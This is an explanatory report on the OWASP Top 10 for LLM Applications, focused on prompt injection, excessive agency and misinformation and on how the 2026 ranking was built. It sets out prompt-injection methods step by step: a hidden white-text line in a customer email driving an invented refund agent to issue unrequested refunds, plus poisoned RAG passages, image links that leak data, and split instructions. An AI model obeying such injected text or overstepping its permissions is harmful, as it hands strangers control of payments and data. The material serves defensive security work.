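# Prompt injection, excessive agency and misinformation as risk categories for applications built on language models

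## How an application built on a language model works

Prompt injection, excessive agency and misinformation are three categories of security risk in software that relies on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The names come from a ranked list called the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community of security practitioners, first published the list in 2023. The current edition (OWASP, 2026) came out on August 3.

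Roughly, prompt injection means that text makes the application behave in a way its developer did not intend. Excessive agency means that the application can do more than its task needs. Misinformation means that the model produces a plausible falsehood and a person or program acts on it. All three depend on what goes into the model and on what people and programs do with its output.

### Tokens and the context window

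An LLM continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the next one:

P(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t)

Software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence, until the answer is complete. *RocketSmith* (2026), a paper on agents that design rockets, summarizes this procedure and the training behind it, in which developers adjust the model's parameters over trillions of tokens of text to make the token that really came next more probable. Later training changes the probabilities so that the model follows instructions and holds a conversation, but it still produces its answer one token at a time. The formula contains no variable for who wrote x_1 or x_t or for whether the continuation is true.

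A common rule of thumb is that a token is about four characters long. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, warns that this rule can be off by 20–40% for program code, structured data or languages other than English.

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines the context window as the hard limit on the number of input tokens a model can process in a single run; people also use the term for the text inside that limit. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's recent Claude models have a window of one million tokens, or about four million characters of English at roughly four characters per token, and its other models have 200,000 tokens. Accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows.

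A model's parameters do not change during a conversation, and it keeps no record from one call to the next. The conversation seems continuous because the application sends the whole history again each time, with the newest message at the end. When the history gets too long, the application can have a model summarise the older part and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. The summary may combine text from several authors into one paragraph in the model's own words.

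### What the application puts into the context

The developer writes the system prompt, a fixed block of instructions that the application places at the start of every call. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists four usual parts: who the assistant is, what it can do, what it must not do, and what form its answers should take. *Context Compaction Theory* reports that the system prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is several hundred lines long. The user's message comes after the system prompt, often with attachments.

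Many applications also fetch documents, because the model's training data will not include a company's internal rules or last week's prices. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on such applications, describes the usual design. A retriever turns the user's question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then searches an index of document passages for those with the nearest embeddings and adds their text to the model's context. The search ranks passages by similarity to the question, without checking who wrote them or whether they are still correct.

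Memory is text that the application stores outside the model and later loads into the context window. *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tools, lists user preferences and summaries of earlier interactions as typical contents. Stored memory remains after the context window is cleared between sessions, so the model can read a sentence in June that was saved in March.

All of this reaches the model as one sequence, which matters for security. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in LLM applications, notes that a token in the prompt carries no mark of its source or authority unless someone encodes one by hand. Model developers do something similar when they label each message with a role, such as system, user or tool, and train the model to give some roles more weight than others. But the labels are in the same sequence as the text, and the weight the model gives them is a learned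 tendency, which is weaker than a rule that other software enforces.

### Tool calls and the agent loop

A model that only writes text cannot take actions such as making a payment, so the developer gives it tools, which are functions the application lets the model call. The model requests the call, but according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it "never runs anything on its own."

Take a refund assistant, an invented application that an online shop uses to answer customers' e-mails and that will serve as the example from here on. A customer writes that the kettle in order 4471 arrived with a cracked lid, and asks for her money back. One tool call then goes like this:

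1. The application sends the model the context together with a schema for each tool. The schema gives the tool's name, a description in plain words, and the arguments it takes.
2. The model generates a structured request in place of an ordinary answer, for example `{"tool": "look_up_order", "order": "4471"}`.
3. Ordinary code, which the shop's developer wrote, reads the name and the arguments and runs the operation, here a database query.
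4. The code appends the result (one kettle, £38, delivered nine days ago) to the conversation and sends the whole thing to the model again.
5. The model generates either another request or a final answer. If it is a request, the application goes back to step 3.

In the kettle example, the loop might run four times, once each to look up the order, search the refund policy, issue the refund and send the reply. Documentation from Cohere, another model developer, shows the same sequence of steps, so the pattern is not unique to one company.

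An application in which the model keeps choosing tools on the basis of earlier results is an agent. *SoK* gives three ways for the loop to end: the agent reaches its goal, it uses up its budget, or the model refuses. In the notation of *AgentSys* (2026), slightly simplified, the context after step k is

c_k = c_{k−1} ⊕ (a_k, y_k)

where a_k is the action the model chose given the context c_{k−1}, y_k is the observation that came back, and ⊕ means appending. Every observation therefore becomes part of the input to every later choice, unless the application removes it. A line of text that came back from a search in step 2 can still affect which tool the model calls in step 9.

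The model sees a tool's schema and results but never its code, and it does not need to see the passwords and keys the code uses. Even so, someone who can steer what the model writes in step 2 can make the code in step 3 use the payment key without having to steal it. In step 3, a developer can also add a check that does not depend on the model, such as a limit on the amount.

Anthropic runs its web search and page-fetching tools on its own servers and usually feeds the results back to the model before the application receives any response. When that happens, the developer's code cannot inspect a web page before the model processes it.

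### Trust boundaries, and words for what goes wrong

In software security, a trust boundary is the line between data a program may rely on and data it may not. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws maintained by the non-profit MITRE, lists mixing the two in one data structure as a weakness (*CWE-501*), because programmers then lose track of which data has been checked. Its example is a web application that stores a username in the session record before checking that the user has logged in. By this standard, a context window routinely mixes trusted and untrusted data.

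The phrase can also mean a line between two components with different levels of trust, as in a 2004 threat modelling textbook quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* An LLM application has boundaries in this sense too, one where outside text enters the context and another where the model's output reaches code that holds credentials.

In this report, untrusted input is any text, image or data that someone other than the developer or the authorised user could have written. *PerMIT* (2026), which proposes a way to protect agents' memory, uses "trust" in a similar sense: it "denotes provenance and authorization, not factual correctness." A stranger's e-mail is therefore untrusted even if it is accurate. Trusted input can also be wrong, such as a policy page that only employees can edit but that is two years out of date.

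Security is usually described as protecting three properties, and *§ 3552. Definitions* in the U.S. Code provides standard definitions of them. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure. The assistant breaches it by sending one customer another customer's address. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, so recording a return that never took place breaches it. Availability means timely and reliable access, which is disrupted if a flood of e-mails stalls the assistant for a day.

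Four more words are easy to run together:

- An attack is something a person does on purpose. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines an attacker as an actor who tries to reach behaviours or resources that the product does not intend for that actor.
- A weakness is a condition in the software that could, under some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability, which is MITRE's term for a flaw that someone can exploit to do damage. It can sit there for years without anything happening.
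- A failure is the event in which the system does the wrong thing.
- The impact is the harm that follows, such as lost money or exposed data.

An application can fail with or without an attack. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives an example of each. In the first, a user asks an assistant to clean up the desktop and it deletes all the files. In the second, the assistant follows malicious instructions hidden in a website. The damage could be the same, but filtering out hostile text would help only in the second case.

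The three risk categories describe different kinds of problem. People use "prompt injection" for the attack, but MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* also lists it as a synonym for a weakness, which is building prompts so that the model fails to distinguish outside input from the developer's directives. Excessive agency is a weakness in the application's design. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions regardless of what made the model malfunction. Misinformation is closer to a failure, because the model has already produced something false. The related weakness is often a missing check, and MITRE has a separate entry, CWE-1426, for products that do not adequately validate a generative model's output.

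### The refund assistant

The shop's support team runs the assistant and counts as its user. Customers only write to it. Ordinary code watches the support mailbox and starts a fresh run of the agent loop for each new e-mail. When a case closes, the code asks the model for a short summary and stores it as memory under the customer's name. These are the inputs:

| Input | Who can write it | Untrusted? |
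|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool schemas | The shop's developers | No |
| Customer's e-mail and attachments | Anyone who has the support address | Yes |
| Passages from the refund policy (RAG) | Employees who can edit the policy folder | No, while only employees can edit it |
| Order record | The shop's own systems, apart from a delivery note that the customer types at checkout | The delivery note is |
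| Summaries of the customer's earlier cases (memory) | The model, working from earlier e-mails | Yes |

A developer is likely to get the last two rows wrong. The order record comes from the shop's own database and looks internal, but it contains a field that any customer can fill in. The model wrote the summaries, but it based them on what strangers sent.

The assistant has four tools, and each tool's code uses its own credential:

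| Tool | What it does | Credential it uses |
|---|---|---|
| `search_policy` | Returns passages from the policy folder | A key that can only read the folder |
| `look_up_order` | Returns the order with a given number | A database account that can read and change every order |
| `send_reply` | Sends an e-mail | A token for the support mailbox that can read, delete and send mail, to any address |
| `issue_refund` | Pays money back to the card used for an order | A payment-provider key that is valid for any past order |

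Only the first credential is limited to what its tool does. The other three allow more, which is an easy mistake for developers to make. For example, the database account may have already existed, and the mail service may have offered full access by default. *MalTool* notes that developers commonly keep credentials in a file on the agent's machine, and that a tool's code runs with the agent's access to that file. If the shop installed `search_policy` from an outside supplier, the supplier's code could access the payment key.

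Several parties act on the assistant's output. The customer reads the reply and decides whether to post the kettle back, throw it away or complain to her bank. The payment provider carries out each refund within seconds, without an employee approving it first. Support staff read the stored summaries when a customer phones, and the model receives them the next time that customer writes.

All three risks can arise in this application. Suppose the e-mail about the kettle also contains a line, in white text on a white background, stating that the customer's last five orders qualify for refunds and that the assistant should issue them now. If the model follows this line and requests the refunds, that is prompt injection. The application has excessive agency because its key is valid for any order and nobody has to approve the refunds, so the requests turn into payments. Even without an attacker,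 the model could refund the wrong order by mixing up two order numbers. Misinformation doesn't require an attacker either. Suppose a customer asks how long he has to return an opened coffee machine, the search returns nothing useful, and the model writes "60 days" when the policy allows 30. He has no reason to doubt the answer, so he sends the machine back on day 45, and the shop refuses it.

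## The OWASP list and how its ranking is made

OWASP is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on securing software. Its best-known publication is a Top 10 of risks in web applications, and the list for LLM applications has the same format. The foundation's GenAI Security Project maintains the LLM list. OWASP (2026) called the list "flagship guidance for identifying and mitigating the most critical security risks" in LLM applications when it announced the current edition. The project has over 30,000 members on LinkedIn, and its sponsors include companies that sell security products.

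Nobody has to follow the list. Respan, which sells security tests for LLM applications, notes in its guide *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) that OWASP is neither a regulator nor a standards body and offers its lists as guidance. But Respan adds that auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline anyway. A shop buying a refund assistant might send the supplier a questionnaire with one question for each of the ten entries, so the list's order and wording can affect what suppliers fix.

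### Three editions

OWASP released version 1.0 of the list on August 1, 2023, and a light revision, version 1.1, that October. The 2025 edition is dated November 18, 2024 in its revision history (OWASP, 2024). The 2026 edition followed 21 months later. Each entry has a code made of its rank and the edition's year, such as LLM03:2026.

The table gives the rank of each current entry in all three editions, following Respan's mapping of old entries to new ones. Where OWASP changed a name, the earlier one is in brackets.

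| Entry in 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | Change, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 | up 3 |
| Supply chain (supply chain vulnerabilities) | 5 | 3 | 4 | down 1 |
| Data and model poisoning (training data poisoning) | 3 | 4 | 5 | down 1 |
| Unbounded consumption (model denial of service) | 4 | 10 | 6 | up 4 |
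| Misinformation (overreliance) | 9 | 9 | 7 | up 2 |
| Hidden context exposure (system prompt leakage) | none | 7 | 8 | down 1 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | none | 8 | 9 | down 1 |
| Improper output handling (insecure output handling) | 2 | 5 | 10 | down 5 |

A code without its year is ambiguous. LLM06 meant sensitive information disclosure in 2023, excessive agency in 2025 and unbounded consumption in 2026. A company that checks a two-year-old "LLM06" finding against the current list will look up the wrong risk.

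Prompt injection has kept its name and its place on the list, but the entry now covers more. Respan notes that the injected input need not come from a user or be visible or readable to a person. In the 2026 edition, OWASP added instructions hidden in images and audio to the existing entry because it thought that many thin new categories would fragment the list for no gain.

The definition of excessive agency hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) still describes it as the weakness that lets damaging actions follow from "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs," and attributes it to too much functionality, permission or autonomy. The bigger change came in the 2025 edition. The 2023 list had a separate entry for insecure plugin design (this report calls plugins tools). According to Respan,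 OWASP split that entry, moving concerns about what a tool may do into excessive agency and concerns about where it came from into supply chain.

OWASP has rewritten the misinformation entry more than any other. In an early draft of the first edition, OWASP (2023) warned that "overreliance on LLMs can lead to misinformation or inappropriate content." In version 1.1, those at risk were "systems or people overly depending on LLMs without oversight" (OWASP, 2023). The 2025 edition renamed the entry and shifted its focus from reliance on the model to the model's output. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* says the risk occurs when models "produce false or misleading information that appears credible." According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 definition adds that the output must be credible enough to influence "a human decision, automated workflow or an agent action."

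In the coffee machine example, the problem under the 2023 wording was that the customer relied on the assistant's "60 days" without checking, while under the 2025 wording it was the false statement itself. The 2026 wording also clearly covers a case with no human reader, in which the assistant stores "60 days" in its memory, reads it back a month later and issues a refund that the policy does not allow.

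### Which entries rose

In the 2026 edition, excessive agency rose three places, from sixth to third, while unbounded consumption rose four, from tenth to sixth. (Unbounded consumption means that someone can make the application run so many or such expensive model calls that it slows down or runs up a ruinous bill.) Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's summary, makes the common mistake of calling excessive agency the "biggest climb on the list," although its own list shows these changes. Excessive agency has climbed the most over all three editions, rising five places since 2023, one more than sensitive information disclosure. Unbounded consumption is now two places lower than its predecessor, which ranked fourth in 2023.

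The usual explanation for the rise of excessive agency is that the applications changed. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs, another security company, that most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, and that by 2026 agents with memory, tool access and permissions had become the norm. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, criticized the ranking in the same article, arguing that an agent with less freedom is also less able to find and repair its own security gaps. His argument is an objection to limiting agents' freedom and doesn't address how often too much freedom causes damage.

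A risk can fall in the ranking without shrinking, so a change of rank is weaker evidence than it looks. Advait Patel, a security engineer who spoke to ReversingLabs, said that the entry at the bottom "dropped because everything above it got more urgent." Some of the movement may also come from changes in what the entries cover. Unbounded consumption rose in the same edition in which OWASP shifted the entry's focus from denial of service to the cost of model calls, and excessive agency had absorbed part of the old plugin entry by the time it reached sixth place.

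### The vote and the incident record

For the first two editions, OWASP ranked the risks by practitioners' judgement alone. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the work began, and that 2026 was the first year with enough data to weigh in the decision. The new method, as ReversingLabs describes it, has four parts:

1. The project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI.
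2. It built classifiers, which are programs that read each record and sort it into a category. They found enough detail in 6,639 records, or 86%. The other 1,075 were too thin to sort.
3. Practitioners voted on which risks matter most, as in earlier years.
4. The project combined the two, with three-quarters of the weight on the vote and one-quarter on the incidents.

The project's leaders gave the vote more weight because the list is a consensus product and because a single noisy year of data could otherwise override the judgement of people who work on these systems every day. They thought giving the data a quarter of the weight was enough to move an entry "by a tier" when the vote and the data differ widely.

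This caution seems right, since the 6,639 incidents come from an unknown number of LLM applications. The web Top 10 draws on data covering more than 2.8 million applications, according to Respan, so it is possible to calculate what share of them has a given flaw. Without a similar total for LLM applications, a category could have a high count either because it is dangerous or because the applications it affects are common. The count also gives trivial and severe incidents the same weight.

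But the vote reflects only the concerns of the people who take part, who are mostly security specialists. They may rank misinformation low partly because many of them do not consider a wrong answer a security problem.

Two entries ranked very differently in the practitioner vote and the incident record. Practitioners put prompt injection first, but it would have fallen out of the top ten on incidents alone. They put misinformation near the bottom, although it ranked near the top by incidents.

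Prompt injection's fall also says something about its numbers. To fall out of the top ten, it must have had at least ten categories ahead of it, so the project sorted incidents into at least eleven. If each incident went into only one category, a category in eleventh place can hold at most one-eleventh of the total:

6,639 ÷ 11 ≈ 603 incidents, or about 9%

The real figure could be far lower. The 1,075 unsorted records outnumber this maximum, so prompt injection could have ranked quite differently if many of them had involved it. There is no particular reason to think they did, but the ranking depends on the unsorted records being a fairly ordinary mixture.

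The vote and the record broadly agreed on the entries in second and third place, but summaries differ over which entry had the closest agreement. Respan reports that OWASP was most confident about sensitive information disclosure, while Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that backs the project, named excessive agency in OWASP's announcement.

### How the vote and the record combine

Invicti, Respan and ReversingLabs all report the weights, but none gives the formula that would show what the weights multiply. The most obvious candidate does not produce the published list.

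Suppose OWASP had averaged ranks. With v for an entry's rank in the vote and d for its rank in the incident data, its score would be

S = 0.75v + 0.25d

and the lowest score would win. If prompt injection was 1st in the vote and 12th in the incidents, its score is 0.75 + 3.00 = 3.75. An entry that came 2nd in both scores 2.00 and takes first place. The exact incident rank hardly matters here. Even in 11th place, the best that is compatible with falling out of the ten, prompt injection scores 3.50 and loses to anything that came 2nd or 3rd in both.

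If sensitive information disclosure had a worse score than that and the same rank in both the vote and the incident record, the rank would have to be 4th or lower. For it to still finish second, the entries that came 2nd and 3rd in the vote would have to score worse than 4.00, which means ranking 11th or lower and 8th or lower, respectively, in the incident record. Those would also be big disagreements, and the summaries report only two. Simple rank averaging is therefore very unlikely.

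An average of scores fits better. Suppose the project turned both the votes and the incident counts into numbers between 0 and 1, where higher means more serious. These figures are invented:

| Entry | Vote score | Incident score | Combined (75/25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.775 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.700 |
| Misinformation | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.413 |

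Prompt injection now stays first and misinformation ranks lower, as in the published list. An entry keeps its lead if its margin in the vote is more than one-third of its deficit in the incident data. Here the margin is 0.30 and the deficit is 0.60, so prompt injection stays ahead. If sensitive information disclosure had scored 0.85 in the vote, it would have come first with a combined score of 0.813. On this reading, prompt injection must have won the vote by a clear margin, which the ranks alone would not show.

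Invicti and Respan both say misinformation has the widest gap between the vote and the incident record, which also suggests that the gap is measured in scores rather than ranks. Prompt injection's ranks differ by at least ten places, from 1st to 11th or lower. For misinformation's ranks to differ by more, it would have to be 12th or lower in the vote even if it came 1st in the incidents. That is possible if practitioners voted on a dozen or more candidates, but a gap in scores wouldn't require that assumption.

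Another possibility is that the leaders decided the final ranking by judgement. Invicti writes that OWASP's explanation for the low count of injections is the main reason the entry keeps its place. If so, someone decided to discount the incident data for prompt injection, and it matters a great deal whether the explanation is true. But ReversingLabs reports that the 75/25 balance determines every final rank, in which case the explanation played no part in the ranking and only helps readers make sense of it.

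### The "defense effect"

OWASP calls its explanation the defense effect. In the 2026 edition, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, it writes, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." If so, the low count understates the risk. The explanation holds only if teams put unusual effort into stopping injections, that effort stops attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and those successes would have appeared in the databases.

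It's plausible that teams work hard to prevent prompt injection, since practitioners have ranked it first in every edition. But none of the summaries gives a figure for spending, and effort alone doesn't seem to reduce the number of recorded incidents. Companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, which ranked second in the 2025 and 2026 editions, and the incident record for leaks matches that high rank. OWASP could reply that many leaks happen without an attacker, for instance when a user pastes confidential data into a chat, so defenses against attackers prevent only some of them. That's a fair reply, but it limits the defense effect to attacks, and the published comparison doesn't separate attacks from accidents.

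The evidence that the effort succeeds is mixed. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. He also said that the early comparison with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that careful programming can largely prevent, had proved false. This fits badly with Invicti's conclusion that low counts "mean the defenses are working." Wilson and Invicti could both be right if defences outside the model prevent the harm. If an injected instruction tells the refund assistant to pay out five orders and the payment code refuses, the model has failed but the shop has no incident to report. In that case the low count would suggest that limits on what applications can do are working, but it would be weak evidence about whether models still follow injected text.

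The link to public databases is the weakest part. A vulnerability database mostly holds flaws that researchers or vendors have reported in widely installed products, whereas the refund assistant is one shop's private application. If the hidden text in the kettle e-mail works, the shop loses some money and perhaps fixes the assistant, but it probably files no report. It also files none if a defence stops the attack, so the public count is the same in both cases. Attention to a type of flaw can even raise the count, because researchers look for the flaws that worry them and publish what they find.

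People who work with vulnerability data have made this kind of complaint before. In 2015, Help Net Security reported a surge in SQL injection vulnerabilities based on entries in the NVD, a U.S. government database. Jericho (2015) objected in *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)* that the figures came from CVE, a catalogue with no guarantee of covering every public disclosure. Such a tally can rise or fall with the amount of work cataloguers do, even if programmers make the mistake and attackers exploit it as often as before.

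There are at least three other explanations for the low count, and none of them requires successful defences.

Under-reporting is the simplest. MIT's *Incident overview*, which sorts reports from the public AI Incident Database, warns that reporting is voluntary and that the data therefore has some sampling bias. This would not change the ranking if the same share of incidents went unreported in every category, but the share may well be larger for injections. A customer who receives a false answer can see it and complain, whereas a shop whose assistant obeyed instructions hidden in white text on a white background may see only an odd refund and put it down to a bug.

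Classification could have a larger effect. "Prompt injection" names the way an incident began, while several other entries name what happened next. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a copy of MITRE's entry on the underlying weakness, describes it as an "attack-oriented term" that people use whichever weakness let the attack through. Take 100 invented incidents that all began with injected text, of which 60 ended in leaked data and 40 in an unwanted action:

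| How the classifier sorts | Prompt injection | Sensitive information disclosure | Excessive agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| By cause | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| By result | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| With several labels allowed | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Each row covers the same incidents. If OWASP's classifiers tended to label incidents by their results, prompt injection would rank lower in the incident record, and the second- and third-place entries would gain the incidents it lost. The close match between the vote and the record on those two entries might then be partly due to injections counted under other labels. Summaries of the 2026 method do not mention whether an incident could have more than one label.

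A separate public dataset, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* by emmanuelgjr, allows several OWASP codes per record, and its sample record has both prompt injection and excessive agency. It defines incidents broadly, including published vulnerabilities, attacks that researchers demonstrated, and an entry for each kind of probe in a testing tool, as well as real breaches. According to a forum post announcing the dataset, it contains 7,725 incidents. This is close to OWASP's 7,714, but the similarity does not show that OWASP used it.

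The choice of databases also affects misinformation's position. A false answer about a returns policy has no faulty product version and no patch, so it is unlikely to appear in a vulnerability database, but people do report such answers to databases of harms. Suppose misinformation makes up 5% of the vulnerability records and 40% of the harm records. If 639 of the 6,639 classified incidents came from the harm database, misinformation would account for about 8% of the total. If 3,000 did, its share would be about 21%. The summaries do not give the actual split, and Invicti mentions only vulnerability databases. The mix of databases could partly explain misinformation's high position, as well as prompt injection's low one.

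The classifiers also make mistakes. MIT reports that its LLM-based tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but that some incidents are still likely to be misclassified. OWASP's classifiers may be as good, but the summaries of its method give no error rate.

Defenses could still be part of the reason for the low number, but the incident counts cannot establish this, because under-reporting, sorting by result and the mix of databases would each produce the same number. Prompt injection's first place therefore rests on the vote. The easiest check would be to relabel the 6,639 records with both a cause and a result, and see whether prompt injection returns to the top ten. To measure the effect of defenses, researchers would need to know how many attacks people attempt, and compare how often attacks succeed against well-defended and poorly defended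 applications.

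## Prompt injection: untrusted text taken as instruction

Prompt injection got its name in September 2022. On September 11, Riley Goodside posted several experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3 on Twitter. In the first, he asked the model to translate a sentence from English into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the directions above it and write "Haha pwned!!", and the model did. The software developer Simon Willison described the experiments the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), and Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) credits him with the name.

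Goodside also tried longer prompts, which warned the model that the text might contain instructions meant to trick it and told it to keep translating. These didn't reassure Willison (2022), who wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, four days after his first post, that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other attacks but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection."

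### A broad definition and a narrow one

According to OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, prompt injection occurs when "user prompts alter the LLM's behavior or output in unintended ways." This definition doesn't specify whose intentions count. Respan reports that the 2026 edition clarifies this by limiting the term to behaviour the application's developer did not intend.

The input can be invisible to people. Infosecurity Magazine notes that it may come from a legitimate user as well as an attacker, and according to the 2025 entry, both users and outside documents can trigger unexpected behaviour by accident.

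Willison defined prompt injection more narrowly, as an attack on software that joins untrusted content to its developer's trusted prompt. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a similar definition in December 2025, in David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It adds that the developer then relies on the model's response as if a robust boundary separated the trusted prompt from the untrusted content. By this definition, part of the fault lies in the application's design, regardless of what an attacker later writes.

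Suppose a customer writes that she wants a refund for order 4471 but is keeping order 4417, and the refund assistant refunds both. OWASP's broad definition covers this because her e-mail changed the assistant's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend, though most engineers would call the extra refund a mistake. The narrow definition excludes it because she wasn't attacking anything, but it also excludes accidents that have the same cause as an attack and could cost the shop just as much.

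### Why models follow text they should only process

Write s for the developer's instructions, u for the untrusted text and y for the model's answer. Since the model receives both texts as one sequence, the application gets its answer from

P(y | s ⊕ u)

where ⊕ means joining the two texts. The answer has to depend on u, because a reply that ignored the customer's e-mail would be useless. What the developer wants is for u to affect the content of the answer while s alone determines the task. In Goodside's experiment, s set the task of translating and u was the sentence to translate, but u changed the task as well. Nothing in the formula keeps these two kinds of influence apart. David C makes the same point when he writes that inside an LLM "there is only ever 'next token'."

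Models learn to give the system prompt extra weight, but this is only a statistical tendency, which can be strong for ordinary e-mails and weak for an unusual one. An attacker can try again with different wording, so even a strong tendency may not be enough. If the assistant followed hidden instructions in 2% of the e-mails that contained them, a customer who sent 50 such e-mails would succeed once on average.

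### The comparison with SQL injection

Programs use the language SQL to query databases. Suppose the shop's code finds customers by pasting the name from a web form between two quotation marks:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Smith'`

This works until a customer named O'Brien fills in the form. The database takes the apostrophe as the end of the name, tries to read the remaining letters as SQL and reports an error. In an SQL injection attack, an attacker can exploit the same flaw by typing an apostrophe followed by valid SQL, which the database will run. Hackaday drew the comparison in 2022 because many attacks work by getting a system to treat data from a user as an instruction.

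Programmers can prevent it with a parameterised query:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?`

The program sends the query and the name separately. The database works out the structure of the query first, with the question mark as a placeholder, and only then fills in the name. The structure depends on the query alone, so it is the same whether the input is Smith, O'Brien or an attack. This guarantee covers only the structure. If the code never checks permissions, someone can still type another customer's name and see her record. But the guarantee holds for every possible input, and a programmer can confirm it by reading the code.

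An LLM has no placeholder of this kind, because even the role labels on messages are part of the same sequence. According to Respan, OWASP acknowledges in its 2026 entry that parameterised queries have no clean equivalent.

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that the comparison is dangerous for this reason. He has noticed that security professionals who know web applications often assume the two attacks are conceptually similar, and so may expect a similar fix. He suggests thinking of an LLM as a confused deputy instead. This is an older term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own. The refund assistant fits the description, since it can pay out refunds and the customer cannot. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls LLMs "inherently confusable."

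He therefore recommends that developers reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks rather than wait for a fix, and says an LLM may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Companies are now adding LLMs to most kinds of software, and he expects a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused if they do it without prompt injection in mind. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. Safer defaults made the flaw rare only after a decade of break-ins and leaks.

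David C writes in one part of his post that the risk "can't be mitigated," and in another that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. Only the second, weaker claim fits his own advice, which includes ways to make attacks harder. The mechanism also supports only the weaker claim. Because the model has no internal boundary between instructions and data, no one can guarantee that it will ignore an injected instruction, but experiments are needed to find out how often a well-trained model will follow one.

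### Direct and indirect injection

A direct injection comes from the user's own input, while an indirect one comes from other content that the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail. Goodside typed his text himself, so his experiment was direct. The indirect form goes back to a 2023 paper by Greshake, Abdelnabi, Mishra and colleagues, *Not what you've signed up for*. Rolling Thunder Security's *OWASP LLM01:2025* lists the paper among its primary references.

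The distinction matters because an indirect attacker needs no access to the application. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to check whether CVs meet the requirements for a job. A candidate hides a line in his CV instructing the LLM to approve him for interview. He deceives the recruiter, who is the user, without ever logging in to the recruiter's system.

Whether an injection is direct or indirect can depend on how the developer set up the application. The refund assistant's users are the support team, so a customer's e-mail can only carry an indirect injection. If the shop let customers chat with the same assistant on its website, the customer would be the user, and the same words would be a direct injection.

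Some cases fall between direct and indirect injection. In Respan's account of the 2026 edition, indirect injection involves content that the user neither wrote nor saw. A support worker who skims a supplier's e-mail and pastes it into a chat with the assistant has seen the text but did not write it. The label hardly matters here. A developer can instead ask who could have written the text, and in this case a stranger could have.

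The kettle e-mail, with its line in white text about the customer's last five orders, would lead to a refund request as follows:

1. The e-mail arrives and the shop's code extracts the text. White text is invisible on a white background because of its formatting, which the code throws away. The hidden line and the complaint about the lid now look the same.
2. The code builds the context from the system prompt, the tool schemas, the stored summaries of the customer's earlier cases and the e-mail.
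3. The model requests `look_up_order` for order 4471, which is what the developer intended. The result goes into the context, and the whole e-mail is still there too.
4. The model generates its next request. The intended one is a refund for the kettle, but the hidden line makes other refunds more probable. The e-mail can include the order numbers, because customers know their own.
5. Suppose the model requests `issue_refund` for a toaster the customer bought in spring. The request has the right format and a real order number, so it looks just like a legitimate one.
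6. The shop's code runs the request with the payment key, and the provider pays.

The customer only sent an e-mail to the shop's published address. The support team might not notice anything wrong, because anyone who opened the e-mail would see just a complaint about a kettle.

### Other carriers

Any content that enters the model's context can carry an injection. In an OWASP example, a user asks a model to summarise a web page. Hidden instructions in the page cause the model to include in its answer an image linked to an outside address. This can leak the user's private conversation, because the address can contain text from the conversation, and a program that loads the image sends the full address to whoever runs the server.

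In another of OWASP's examples, an attacker edits a document in the collection that a RAG application searches. The edited passage has no effect until someone asks a question that retrieves it. To do this to the refund assistant, an attacker would need an employee's access to the policy folder. The order records are easier to reach because they include delivery notes written by customers. A note would enter the context through the result of `look_up_order`, and a check that covers only incoming e-mail would miss it.

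Images and audio can also carry instructions. A customer might attach a photo of the kettle with writing on it that is too faint for a person to notice but that an image-processing model can read. OWASP warned in its 2025 edition that the techniques then available had trouble detecting attacks that combine an image with text. An attacker can also split an instruction into parts. OWASP describes a résumé containing separate parts that take effect together when a model evaluates the whole document. A filter that checks one passage at a time might miss the attack.

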